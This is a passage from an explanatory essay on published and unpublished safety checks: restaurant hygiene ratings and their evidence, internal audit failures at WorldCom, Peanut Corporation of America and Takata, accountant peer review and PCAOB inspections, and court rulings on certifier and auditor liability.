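| **Rest of California** | Without cards, Los Angeles would have followed the rest of the state | The outbreak hit the south much harder |
| **Central and northern California** | Without cards, Los Angeles would have followed places outside the outbreak | Los Angeles was already recovering from a peak that those places never had |
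| **Rest of southern California** | The cards did not affect hygiene in neighbouring counties | If they did, this comparison hides some of the benefit |
| **Other digestive disorders** | Without cards, these would have moved in step with food poisoning | They were rising while food poisoning fell |

The outbreak explains the pattern better than spillovers do. The cards should have had their earliest and largest effect in Los Angeles, where inspectors needed months to visit about 20,000 restaurants. But the model's estimated effect for the first three months of 1998 was the same size across all of southern California. Adding just 1993 and 1994 to the data also showed that northern California had followed a different trend from Los Angeles before the cards, while the rest of southern California had not.

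### A randomised trial in Seattle

Ho's group had found the problem in the Los Angeles study while planning an experiment in King County, which includes Seattle. The county divided itself into four regions and introduced ratings in one region each quarter of 2017, in random order. The group could not randomise individual restaurants because laboratory tests had linked only 21 of the county's 3,280 complaints from 2011 to 2016 to a particular restaurant.

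*Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020) found no sign that the ratings reduced illness. Reported foodborne illness rose by 14% in places with ratings relative to places without them, though this could easily be due to chance. The most favourable result consistent with the data was a fall of about 7%. The trial had about an 85% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one claimed for Los Angeles.

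The county also hired outside observers to watch how restaurants handled food. The observers gave no grades and sent owners no reports, so they had no reason to be lenient to avoid arguments with owners. They recorded 3% more violations in regions with ratings and 5% fewer in restaurants that had already had a rated inspection, but neither difference was statistically significant. These observations are better evidence of how kitchens handle food than official scores are, and they give little support to the idea that owners clean up when they expect diners to see the result.

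But the design could have missed a real improvement if owners in the later regions, knowing that ratings would reach the whole county within a year, cleaned up early. Regions with and without ratings would then have looked alike even though the policy was working. The illness data also covered little more than a year after the first ratings, so they would not show slower improvements. And people sometimes eat outside their own region, which would shrink any difference between the regions.

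Ratings may also have helped the county detect outbreaks. It confirmed more outbreaks from diners' complaints after ratings began, perhaps because each placard had a code that led to instructions for reporting illness. Most of the increase came from the first region in the first few months, so publicity about the launch or a shellfish outbreak could also explain it.

Even on the most optimistic reading of the trial, Handan-Nader and colleagues put the health benefit at about $220,000 a year. For comparison, during two years of preparation the county had devoted between 5% and 20% of the effort of an $11 million food safety programme to ratings.

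### Grade inflation

King County's own inspectors recorded fewer serious violations once those violations counted towards a public rating. They went on recording minor violations, which did not count, at about the same rate. Since the outside observers saw no clear change in the kitchens, the most likely explanation is that inspectors became less willing to record violations that would hurt a restaurant's rating.

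A restaurant in San Diego needs 90 points for an A, and in 2011 scores bunched at or just above 90, with far fewer just below. Restaurants are unlikely to have controlled their hygiene precisely enough to produce this pattern, which suggests that inspectors inflated some scores. In 1980, one San Diego inspector said that some colleagues gave a B for 89 points, but that he usually gave the owner a warning instead. Handan-Nader and colleagues also cite research by Kovacs and others, who found more of this inflation where the inspector and the restaurant had social ties.

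Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), a study of restaurant grading in ten American jurisdictions, found that so many San Diego restaurants had an A that the grade gave diners little information. New York's grades varied more, but Ho and colleagues later summarised the study as finding that the city's inspectors differed too much for its grades to be reliable, and that grading distorted how the city used its inspectors. A cut-off makes such differences more serious. New York gives an A for 13 violation points or fewer, so a kitchen that one inspector scores at 12 and another at 15 would get an A only from the first, even though the two nearly agree.

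Owners of small, minority-owned restaurants in King County were especially worried about this, according to the Healthy Food Policy Project. The county responded with the inspector training that Ho tested, and it designed its ratings to smooth out the remaining differences. Each rating uses the last four inspections, counts only serious violations and adjusts for how strict inspectors are in that area. The county can also recalculate the cut-offs each year, so that restaurants do not all move into the top category if inspectors become more lenient overall. Inspectors can still overlook serious violations, but these measures limit how much one lenient visit can mislead diners.

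### New York's letter grades

New York City introduced its grades in July 2010. In *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections*, Firestone and Hedberg (2018) found that salmonella infections in the city then fell by about 5% a year relative to the rest of New York State.

That is encouraging, but the study assumes that without grades, New York City would have followed the same trend as the rest of the state, and the same kind of assumption failed in Los Angeles. New York also began inspecting restaurants with poor scores more often when it introduced grades. If kitchens improved, the extra inspections may have contributed as much as the posted grades. People also catch Salmonella from supermarket food and while travelling, so part of any change may be unrelated to restaurants.

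*Impact of a Letter-Grade Program* (Wong et al., 2015) reports a 2012 telephone survey in which 91% of New Yorkers approved of the scheme and 88% said they considered grades when deciding where to eat. People may exaggerate how often they do this, particularly in a survey about hygiene. The study also found that restaurants became about 35% more likely to score in the A range on an unannounced inspection. Given the evidence from King County, it is hard to know how much of this increase came from cleaner kitchens and how much from changes in how inspectors scored them.

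A survey of American food safety agencies found that those requiring restaurants to post results on the premises reported fewer outbreaks than those publishing them only online. But agencies choose how to publish, and those that require posting on the premises may have more money, better-trained inspectors or different kinds of restaurants. Outbreak counts also depend on how hard an agency looks for outbreaks and whether sick diners report their illness. Judged by these counts, King County's scheme would look like a failure, because the county confirmed more outbreaks after it introduced placards.

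### Optional and compulsory display in Britain

The UK offers a better test of what businesses do when they can choose whether to display their rating. The 0-to-5 hygiene ratings for England, Wales and Northern Ireland all appear on a public website. Wales has required businesses to display their rating on the premises since November 2013, and Northern Ireland has done so since October 2016, but display remains optional in England.

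The Food Standards Agency sends auditors on unannounced visits to check whether businesses display their food hygiene rating stickers. In late 2025, they found stickers on display at 95% of businesses in Wales, 92% in Northern Ireland and 70% in England. The countries differed more in which businesses displayed a sticker than in how many did.

| Current rating | English businesses displaying a sticker |
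|---|---|
| **5 (very good)** | 81% |
| **4 (good)** | 51% |
| **3 (generally satisfactory)** | 29% |
| **0 to 2 (improvement necessary)** | 1 of 20 |

In Wales, 16 of 19 businesses rated 0 to 2 displayed a sticker, as did 4 of 6 in Northern Ireland. These samples are small, so the agency's auditors also visited 413 low-rated businesses in England. Only 71 displayed a sticker, and only one of those stickers showed a valid rating, so a sticker at a low-rated English business is almost certainly wrong. Most of the wrong stickers apparently showed a rating from an earlier inspection. Diners will see few of these, because only about 3% of English businesses have a rating this low, and 95% of the stickers in the main English audit were correct.

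Economic theory predicts that voluntary disclosure will work better than this. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that if firms can prove their quality at no cost, nearly all will. The best firms disclose first. Customers then assume that the rest are worse, which gives the best of the rest a reason to disclose too, and so on until only the worst firms have no reason to. English businesses can prove their rating with a free sticker, yet about half of those rated 4 and most of those rated 3 don't display one.

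In England, a missing sticker doesn't usually mean a low rating. If the share of English businesses with a 5 matches the three-country average of 77%, then about 15 in every 100 businesses have the top rating but no sticker. About 30 in 100 have no sticker, so roughly half of those have a 5. About 8% of businesses without a sticker have a rating of 0 to 2, compared with 3% of all businesses. A missing sticker is therefore some reason for caution, but diners would do better to look the business up.

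Businesses often give practical reasons for not displaying a rating. In the agency's telephone survey, 26% of the English businesses that admitted not displaying theirs said they had nowhere suitable to put the sticker, and 18% said they had never received one. Asked what would persuade them to display it, 20% said a better rating, which was the most common answer. Most English businesses (86%) claimed to display their rating, but the auditors found that only 70% did.

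A few firms may choose not to disclose their grades because they are confident. Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary grades for restaurants in 2011, and *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) examines which restaurants agreed to have theirs posted online. Only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse grades generally disclosed less, but among those with an A, the cleaner ones disclosed less often. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants were showing that they didn't need the grade, much as the large, profitable American companies of the 1920s could do without an audit.

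### What compulsion changed

According to the Food Standards Agency, 68% of businesses in Northern Ireland displayed a rating in 2015, the year before the law required it, compared with 92% in 2025. England went from 57% to 70% over the same decade without such a law. If Northern Ireland would have matched England's rise without the law, the law could account for the other 11 points or so of its increase.

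A law requiring businesses to display their ratings does not make all of them do so at once. In Wales, auditors found ratings on display at only 73% of businesses in 2015, two years after display became compulsory. They counted only the new official stickers, so some of the other businesses may have been displaying old ones. Food Safety News' *Only a quarter of firms with low hygiene ratings display scores* (2020) reports later audits in which 89% of Welsh businesses had a sticker visible from outside, compared with 55% in England.

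It is much less clear that compulsory display made food safer. The Grocer reports that the Chartered Institute of Environmental Health, a professional body, believes it raised standards in Wales and Northern Ireland. There is no obvious sign of this in the agency's own survey. Among businesses that reported a rating of 4 or less, 82% in England said they were making changes to improve it, compared with 83% in Wales and 80% in Northern Ireland. The most common changes were better paperwork and repairs. Businesses in Wales were also less likely than average to have a 5 (71%, compared with 77% across the three countries), although Wales may have a different mix of businesses. Low-rated English businesses may be working just as hard to improve because customers can find their ratings online, or because an inspector will come back whether or not they display them.

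The Food Standards Agency's *Food and You 2* regularly surveys thousands of adults. In rounds before late 2024, nearly nine in ten had heard of the food hygiene ratings, but only about four in ten said they had checked one in the past year. This gap is a good argument for putting the rating on the door, where people will see it without having to look it up.

The Chartered Institute has renewed its call for compulsory display in England, and 86% of English businesses told the agency that it would be a good thing, though most of them have a good rating to show. The rules have also not kept pace with online ordering, where customers don't see a rating displayed at the door. About 41% of English businesses now sell through at least one of the three big delivery apps, but only 9% of those with their own website show their rating there.

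### Grades, full reports and failures

A grade is easy to read, but it hides most of what the inspector found and creates strong pressure to raise scores that fall just below a cut-off. A full report shows whether a restaurant lost points for a cracked floor tile or for lukewarm chicken. Few diners will read full reports, but journalists, insurers and researchers will, and they can use them to check the inspectors as well as the restaurants. For example, the bunching at 90 points in San Diego can be seen in the individual scores but not in the letter grades.

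Publishing failures gives owners something more specific to fear. Handan-Nader and colleagues contrast King County's placards with research by Matthew Johnson on the US workplace safety regulator, which began issuing press releases about firms with large fines. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson compared the effects of fines just above and just below the cut-off for a press release. Other nearby firms broke fewer rules after a release, and he estimated that the regulator would have needed about 210 extra inspections for the same improvement. This is stronger evidence than most restaurant studies offer that the prospect of exposure changes how firms behave. But it concerns large penalties and bad publicity, which are far more serious than what an ordinary restaurant faces when its rating slips from 5 to 4.

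Displaying hygiene ratings is optional in England, so customers can't tell why a restaurant has no sticker on show. Buyers have the same problem when a company lacks a voluntary certificate. Compulsory display solves this for restaurants. A voluntary scheme could largely solve it by requiring applicants to agree, before the check, that the scheme may publish the result whether they pass or fail.

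### What publication has been shown to change

The best evidence suggests that publishing hygiene scores changes where people eat. The dispute about illness did not overturn the Los Angeles sales figures. A later study of Yelp, the restaurant review site, also found that when the site began to show hygiene scores, restaurants with poor ones received about 12% fewer calls, requests for directions and clicks through to their websites than other restaurants. Publication also has a harmful effect on what inspectors write down.

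There is much less evidence that ordinary grades make kitchens cleaner. Nobody has shown convincingly that they reduce illness, though none of the studies could rule out a fall of a few per cent. Grades give owners more reason to seek a good result, which they can get either by cleaning the kitchen or by persuading the inspector. To tell which is happening, the people who run a grading scheme need somebody to recheck a sample of kitchens without grading them, as King County's observers did.

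## Internal review that stays unpublished

Inspectors in King County recorded fewer serious violations once those violations counted towards a restaurant's public rating. People may record less when they know their findings will hurt somebody, which is a good argument for keeping a company's own reviews private. A cook who forgot to check a fridge is more likely to admit it to a colleague than to a newspaper, and if she admits it right away, the restaurant can throw out the food before anyone eats it.

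Published counts of faults can also mislead outsiders. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) studied nursing teams in two hospitals and found that the better-led teams recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses felt safe reporting them. A patient who chose the ward with the fewest recorded errors could have ended up with a worse-led team.

Companies also have honest reasons for secrecy. Competitors could learn how a kettle works from its maker's test file, and a thief could use a report on weak payment controls to steal from the company. These are reasons to keep detailed findings from the public, but much weaker reasons to keep them from directors or a regulator.

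### How internal checks work

Each year, a company's internal auditors decide which parts of the business carry the most risk and visit some of them. In a purchasing department, they might trace a sample of payments from the order to the bank account, agree on fixes for any faults with the manager, and return later to check that the fixes were made. An outside auditor looks for errors large enough to matter to the accounts as a whole, while an internal auditor can spend a month on one warehouse. In a well-designed system, the head of internal audit reports to a committee of independent directors, so that the managers under review cannot suppress a finding.

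Better internal audit seems to go with better behaviour. *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2015) found less misconduct by managers at companies with stronger internal audit departments. But this may be because well-run companies spend more on internal audit. *Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2020) partly addressed this problem by comparing units within one multinational company. Managers of audited units reported a larger fall in risk than managers of similar unaudited units. However, these were the managers' own opinions, and those who had spent weeks answering auditors' questions may have wanted to believe the audit helped.

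Food plants use a method called hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP. The food company Pillsbury developed it in the 1960s with NASA and the US Army to make safe food for astronauts. Pillsbury could not rely on testing finished meals, because it would have had to destroy much of each batch to be confident that the rest was safe.

Under HACCP, staff list what could make the food dangerous and find the steps where they can prevent it. For each of these critical control points, they set a measurable limit, decide how to monitor it, and plan what to do if it isn't met. They also keep records and check that the plan works. In a dairy, for example, milk may have to stay at 72°C for at least 15 seconds. If the milk is too cool, a valve automatically sends it back for reheating, without a manager's permission.

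The US Department of Agriculture began requiring HACCP in large meat and poultry plants in 1998. About 20% of chicken carcasses had tested positive for Salmonella before the rule, and around 10% did in the first years after it. The same rule introduced government Salmonella tests with a limit for each plant, so the drop cannot be attributed to HACCP alone. By 2005 the rate was back to about 16%, although the plants still had their HACCP plans.

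Similarly, *The Economic Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) found fewer illnesses linked to fruit juice after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required juice makers to use HACCP. But the rule also required them to destroy or remove 99.999% of the most dangerous germs. Most of the evidence for HACCP therefore comes from cases where it was backed by a legal standard and government inspection.

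### WorldCom's internal auditors

WorldCom was one of America's largest telephone companies. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), which presents the findings of a committee of new directors, says that WorldCom's finance staff made more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and 2002. Much of the fraud concerned fees that WorldCom paid other companies to carry its calls. These were running costs and should have reduced profit immediately. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, inflated WorldCom's reported profit by having staff record $3.85 billion of these fees as assets, as if the company had bought equipment.

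On 29 May 2002, WorldCom's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, asked why the company's reports on capital spending did not match. A finance employee attributed part of the difference to "prepaid capacity", a term apparently new to them. David Myers, the controller, emailed Cooper questioning whether the audit was worthwhile, and Sullivan asked her to postpone it until the third quarter. Her team carried on. Gene Morse, one of its managers, got into the computerised accounts and quickly found the first false entry, because the entries were enormous and in round numbers. On 17 June, Myers admitted that he had no documents to support them. WorldCom announced the problem publicly on 25 June, less than four weeks after the auditors first heard of prepaid capacity.

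Cooper could bypass Sullivan, even though her department reported to him for many purposes. Early in the audit she told Max Bobbitt, who chaired the board's audit committee, and the outside auditor, KPMG. Bobbitt later refused Sullivan's request to delay telling the rest of the committee. KPMG had replaced Arthur Andersen only on 16 May, according to WorldCom's statement to the SEC, so it had no earlier opinion on these accounts to defend. The board fired Sullivan, although some directors had found his explanation reasonable and doubted that KPMG understood the industry. Those directors might well have accepted his explanation if KPMG had been less firm.

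WorldCom is often treated as a model case for internal audit, but Beresford and colleagues give many reasons to think the discovery depended on luck. The fraud had gone on for about three years. Cooper's internal audit department had left financial questions to Andersen until shortly before the discovery, and WorldCom had nearly twice as many employees per internal auditor as its competitors. The audit committee met for only three to five hours a year. Several accountants knew or suspected that the entries were wrong, but they feared for their jobs and did not take effective action. Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive who had dominated the board, had resigned in April. If Cooper had found the same entries a year earlier, with Ebbers in charge and Andersen still the auditor, she would probably have found it harder to expose them.

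### Peanut Corporation of America's laboratory tests

Peanut Corporation of America's own tests showed salmonella in its products, so it didn't need an auditor to find the problem. Its customers often required a certificate with each batch of peanuts or peanut paste, showing that a sample had tested negative for bacteria. According to the Eleventh Circuit's opinion in *USA v. Michael Parnell, et al* (2018), the company retested contaminated products until it got a negative result, on the orders of its president, Stewart Parnell. It also shipped some products before their results arrived, and others after a confirmed positive.

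Retesting after a positive result can make a company much less likely to stop a contaminated batch. Bacteria may contaminate only part of a batch, so a sample from another part can easily test negative. Suppose each test has a 60% chance of finding salmonella in a contaminated batch. A company that acts on the first result stops 60% of these batches. A company that tests up to three times and ships after the first negative stops only the batches that test positive all three times, which is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%.

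In June 2008 the company's quality director wrote to the manager of another plant that the factory in Blakely, Georgia, had a salmonella problem at least every other week, but "when retested by a different lab it comes back ok". By then the company was also avoiding many of the tests. It took samples from one batch of paste, labelled them with the numbers of future batches, and used the results to certify paste that nobody had tested. Between January 2008 and January 2009, more than 60% of the paste batches for Kellogg had no bacterial test.

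Kellogg also relied on outside auditors, who gave the Georgia plant good reports in 2007 and 2008. Kellogg's chief executive told Congress that these reports mentioned none of the hygiene problems regulators later found, according to Supermarket News. Nestlé sent its own auditors instead, according to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009). At the Georgia plant in 2002, they found rodent droppings, insects and no plan to control hazards such as salmonella. They found similar problems at the supplier's Texas plant in 2006, and Nestlé refused to buy from it.

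Nestlé's unpublished audits protected its own customers but not Kellogg's. Kellogg eventually recalled more than 7 million cases of products, at a cost of at least $65 million. HeraldNet's *Food industry safety inspections challenged* (2009) points out that the laboratories that found salmonella had no legal duty to warn the government either.

A jury convicted Parnell in 2014, and he received a 28-year prison sentence. Food Processing's *Parnell Brothers Lose Appeal of Peanut Corporation Salmonella Convictions* (2025) reports that the appeals court again upheld his and his brother's convictions in August 2025.

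Since September 2009, American food companies have had to tell the FDA within 24 hours if they find that their food is likely to cause serious harm. They don't have to report a problem they caused if they catch it before the food leaves their control and then correct it or destroy the food. This preserves much of the case for confidentiality, because a factory can still deal privately with a bad batch in its warehouse.

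### Takata's airbag data

The Japanese company Takata was the world's second-largest airbag supplier. An airbag's inflator burns a chemical to fill the bag with gas in a fraction of a second. If it produces gas too quickly, its metal casing can burst and throw fragments at the driver. Takata admitted in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, signed in 2017, that it had given carmakers false test results from about 2000 to 2015, which some of its executives called "XX-ing" the data. It had known since about 2000 that some inflators were rupturing in tests.

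Takata employees objected repeatedly. In January 2005 Bob Schubert, an engineer, sent a vice president a memo listing eight changes to test reports, according to minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. The changes turned failures into passes and deleted some results. In 2013 a director told a senior vice president that Takata was misrepresenting its production records to limit a recall, and refused to attend any meeting about the limits. His superior sent someone else to present the limits.

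Takata had the usual channels for such complaints. It set up a senior compliance committee and a whistleblower hotline in about 2006. By 2009 senior executives had a report documenting some of the falsifications, but Takata disciplined nobody until 2015. It promoted some of the people most involved. By February 2016 investigators had linked the rupturing inflators to at least ten deaths and more than 100 injuries.

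Automatic checks also prevent harm only if somebody notices when they stop working. Between 2000 and 2002, a machine at Takata's factory in Moses Lake, Washington, could reject propellant tablets that it had not pressed hard enough, but an operator had switched this function off, according to an earlier report by minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. Takata did not learn of this until 2013.

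Takata denied that the altered results in Schubert's memo were directly related to the ruptures. The fraud doesn't explain every defect, since some may have come from bad manufacturing that honest design tests would have missed. How much the carmakers knew is also disputed. Takata accepted in its plea that they would have refused the inflators or insisted on repairs if they had seen the real results. Safety Research & Strategies (2017), a vehicle-safety consultancy, called this "nonsense". If the consultancy is right, honest reports alone might not have been enough, because the carmakers also had to be willing to act on them.

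### Who received the finding

In all three companies, an employee knew something was wrong. The companies differed mainly in whether the finding reached someone who could overrule the managers responsible.

| | What employees found | Who received it | Who could act against management's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WorldCom** | False accounting entries | The audit committee's chair and a new outside auditor | The board, which fired the finance chief |
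| **Peanut Corporation of America** | Salmonella in its products | The people who were shipping them | Customers and the FDA, but the company hid results from them |
| **Takata** | Altered test results | Senior engineering and quality managers | Carmakers and regulators, but they received false information |

Internal review needs more than a reporting line on an organisation chart. Cooper's formal position was weak, but Bobbitt supported her and KPMG could refuse to approve the accounts. Takata had a committee and a hotline, but complaints went to executives who had reasons to protect the company or themselves.

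These three famous cases show how honest findings can have little effect on a company whose leaders would rather not know, but they cannot establish how often internal review works. When it succeeds, a manager usually fixes the fault and nobody outside hears about it. Failures also stay hidden until an illness, a bankruptcy or a lawsuit exposes them.

### Accountants who reviewed one another

From the late 1970s until 2002, American accounting firms supervised one another. Every three years, a firm that audited listed companies had another firm review its procedures and a sample of its audits. The reviewer's overall opinion went into a public file. The reviewer's working papers and the details of individual audits stayed private. The profession paid for a Public Oversight Board to oversee the system.

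Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001 and gave it a favourable opinion. Andersen announced the result in January 2002, a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy. The review had not covered the Enron audit, which was already under investigation. A firm with thousands of clients can have generally sound procedures and still do one disastrous audit, but the review could reassure few people outside the profession because it had left out the audit they cared about most.

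Critics also complained that no large firm had ever failed a review. Each reviewer knew that a competitor would soon review it, and all of them had an interest in persuading Congress that the profession could supervise itself. The Public Oversight Board voted to dissolve itself the same month, in protest at plans to replace it.

Peer review was more useful for smaller firms than this history suggests. *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) found that audit firms gained clients after clean opinions and lost them after critical ones. Clients apparently trusted the public reports. They may have been right to, because *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?* (Casterella, Jensen and Knechel, 2009) found that the faults reported in peer reviews were associated with later malpractice claims. Peer review therefore seems to have identified some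 weak small firms but failed to reassure the public about the largest.

### Twelve months to fix the problem

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which took over in 2003, writes each inspection report in two parts. It publishes the first, which describes faults in particular audits without naming the clients. The second contains criticisms of the firm's quality controls, such as how it trains staff or supervises partners. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Board must keep those criticisms secret if the firm addresses them to the Board's satisfaction within twelve months. If the firm doesn't, the Board can publish them.

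This gives a firm an incentive to fix its faults quickly that it would not have under full secrecy or immediate publication. With full secrecy, it would risk little by ignoring the criticism. If the Board published at once, the firm would be embarrassed however quickly it fixed the faults, and would have more reason to argue with the inspectors. The delay disadvantages companies that hire the firm in the meantime, since they cannot know about its faults.

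In practice the delay can be much longer than a year. The Board inspected Deloitte in 2007 and sent its report in May 2008. It did not publish its criticisms of the firm's quality controls until October 2011, so a company that chose Deloitte in 2009 could not have read them.

The effect of threatening publication depends partly on what a firm loses when the Board publishes. Albert Nagy (2014), in *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation*, found that smaller audit firms lost business after the Board published criticisms they had not resolved. The largest firms may have less to fear, because a multinational company has only four of them to choose from and may already buy consulting from one or two of the others.

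It is much harder to find out whether firms that escape publication have improved. Outsiders cannot see what the Board criticised or what the firms did about it, so they have to trust the Board's judgement. The public record would look much the same whether the firms had fixed all their faults or the Board was too easily satisfied.

Secrecy may also have deprived clients of useful information. In *Auditing the Auditors* (2010), Lennox and Pittman found that clients had switched firms in response to peer reviews but did not do so in response to the Board's public reports. They argue that people now know less about the quality of audit firms, because the peer reviewers gave an overall opinion and the Board keeps its overall assessment private. The Board is more independent than the peer reviewers were, and its inspections may well have improved audits more, even if they are less useful to somebody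 choosing an auditor.

### Reliance on a review that nobody outside sees

An unpublished review can make a company safer. If a peanut factory finds salmonella and destroys the batch, its customers benefit even if they never hear about it. But the review gives them no reason to trust the factory, because they can't tell whether it destroys bad batches or ships them.

Outsiders learn little from a company's announcement that it has an internal review. Peanut Corporation of America had a quality director and Takata had a compliance committee, just as an AI company may have a safety team. Outsiders learn more only if someone they have reason to trust can see the findings and would speak up or act if the findings were bad.

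A fair objection is that people constantly rely on reviews they never see, and that at least some of this reliance is clearly warranted. Passengers board aircraft without reading the mechanics' reports, and parents give their children milk without asking for the dairy's temperature records. But they are relying largely on regulators' powers, whether or not they think about them. A government inspector can demand the dairy's records and stop it selling milk, and an aviation regulator can ground an airline.

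American regulators examine banks but keep their ratings secret, while deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. At Silicon Valley Bank, more than 90% of deposits were uninsured. When the bank announced losses in March 2023, its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. Those customers had left their money there for years, so something had given them confidence in the bank, but the existence of confidential examinations did not reassure them once they had reason to worry. The examiners had found serious problems, and 31 of their criticisms were still unresolved when the bank failed.

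The objection is strongest for air travel, because passengers have evidence besides the law. Crashes are public, and large airlines in rich countries have very few of them. A long safety record can justify reliance even if nobody outside sees the internal reviews, but only where failures appear quickly and are hard to hide. Takata's safety record looked good for years because its propellant could take a long time to deteriorate. By the time its airbag inflators began to rupture on the road, they were in millions of cars.

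## What follows when a certificate is wrong

Takata pleaded guilty over its false airbag data and went bankrupt in 2017. A checker that wrongly passes a firm usually loses much less than the firm does. It may have to pay damages to people who relied on it, a supervisor may fine or ban it, or the public may stop relying on its mark. Each can happen without the others. For example, investors can stop relying on an auditor before any court has ruled against it, and a certifier can fight over damages for years while doctors keep accepting its certificates.

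In the earlier incentive calculation, all three add to what a dishonest checker would lose if exposed, but only damages also compensate the victims.

### Why auditors owe outsiders so little

In February 1924 the New York accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, was worth just over $1 million, but it was insolvent. A Stern employee had added $706,843 of fake sales to the ledger, and the auditors had included them without checking. They gave Stern 32 copies of the balance sheet, knowing that the company would show them to banks and other lenders. Ultramares, a finance company, had refused to lend to Stern without a certified balance sheet. It made the loan after receiving one of the copies, and lost its money when Stern went bankrupt. Ultramares sued the accountants, and a jury awarded it $187,576.

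Benjamin Cardozo, the chief judge of New York's highest court, agreed that the audit looked careless. The 17 invoices behind the imaginary sales had no shipping numbers. The auditors had also found errors of $303,863 in a stock list that totalled only $347,219, and had simply corrected the figure. But in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) held that the auditors owed Ultramares no duty to be careful, because otherwise one blunder could make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

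He contrasted the case with an earlier one in which a seller had asked public weighers to weigh some beans and give the buyer a copy of the certificate. They got the weight wrong, and the court made them repay what the buyer had overpaid. The weighers knew who would rely on their certificate and for what purpose, whereas Stern could show his 32 copies to anyone.

Cardozo still allowed fraud claims against auditors. He sent the fraud claim in this case back for a new trial because the auditors had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched the books, and a jury might decide that they had never checked. A jury could also infer from sufficiently gross carelessness that an auditor didn't believe its own opinion.

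Cardozo thought that only legislators should make a bigger change, and Congress soon made one for people who buy newly issued shares. William O. Douglas, who helped draft the Securities Act of 1933, wrote that it protected these investors as fully as Ultramares had asked the court to protect a lender (quoted in Wiesen, 1978, *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors*).

British judges set a similar limit almost sixty years after Cardozo. Caparo, a British company, bought shares in another, Fidelity, and then took it over. Caparo claimed that it had relied on accounts that overstated Fidelity's profits and that the auditors, Touche Ross, had been negligent. The Court of Appeal held that the auditors owed a duty to Caparo as an existing shareholder, but not as an outside investor. In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords rejected Caparo's claim in both capacities.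 It held that Parliament required audits so that shareholders could exercise their rights at general meetings, not to help anybody decide which shares to buy.

The court assumed that Caparo's version of events was true, so it did not decide whether the audit was careless. Fidelity could still sue the auditors, because they had worked for it, and it did so under Caparo's ownership. Somebody who buys a whole company can therefore try to recover the money through that company, but a bank or a small investor usually can't.

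### How much a careless auditor should pay

Lord Bridge, a judge in Caparo, objected that a wider duty would let the whole world use an auditor's expertise for its own purposes without paying. Cardozo likewise doubted that a businessman who gets a certificate free expects any more protection. These objections are less persuasive when a company buys an audit mainly to reassure outsiders. Stern wanted 32 copies of the certified balance sheet to borrow from lenders who could not check the ledger themselves.

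A New Zealand appeal court had accepted something like this argument in the 1970s. Most of its judges held that auditors owed a duty to a takeover bidder because a bid was likely. The House of Lords preferred a narrower view that Lord Denning had set out in 1951. He thought accountants should owe a duty to people they show the accounts to, or know their client will show them to, but only for the transaction the accountants have in mind. In the case before him, the duty would have covered an investor's first £2,000 but not the £200 he added after two months with the company.

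Courts are right to worry about the size of claims. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million for an audit and has a 1% chance of making a mistake that costs investors $500 million and that a court later judges careless. The auditor's expected damages are $5 million, five times its fee, so it would have to charge far more or turn away risky clients, including honest ones.

A cap on damages would deal with this and still give outsiders some compensation. If the cap were $20 million, the auditor would expect to pay $200,000 per audit, which it could probably insure. But the cap would do little to deter dishonesty, because an auditor with a 5% chance of exposure would expect to pay only $1 million for protecting a client worth $10 million to it. Germany has capped auditors' damages for decades. After Wirecard collapsed, it raised the cap for listed companies from €4 million to €16 million and removed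 it for gross negligence.

Judges have been more willing to let people sue when a bad certificate leads to physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California woman said she had slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal. The appeal court let her sue the publisher, which had neither made nor sold the shoes. The court did not decide whether the publisher had been negligent in awarding the seal. Cardozo had distinguished careless words from dangerous goods, whose makers can owe a duty to strangers. A safety mark consists of words about goods, so it's hard to predict which rule a court will apply.

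### TÜV Rheinland and the breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) went into liquidation within two weeks of the French inspection that exposed its cheap silicone gel. Women with PIP implants could get little from a bankrupt company, so many sought compensation from its German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, instead (Medical Xpress, 2018).

In the first large case, a commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay each woman about $3,300, according to FDAnews. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned the award in 2015, ruling that a certifier had no duty to take samples or test implants on the market. About 1,700 women were then supposed to repay the money, until France's highest court quashed the appeal ruling in 2018. By then TÜV had paid €5.7 million, its lawyer said, as reported by the Jersey Evening Post.

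Between those two rulings, in February 2017, the European Court of Justice decided that European law gave such certifiers no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But once a certifier had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps. Germany's highest civil court then dismissed the claim of the German woman who had brought the case, because she had not shown that TÜV had any such evidence.

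French judges applied the same rule and found that TÜV did have evidence. PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet that year it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. TÜV's auditors admitted that they had checked the purchasing department's accounts. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court, held that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly and justified a surprise visit. The auditors could have noticed it without laboratory tests by comparing the gel PIP bought with the implants it made.

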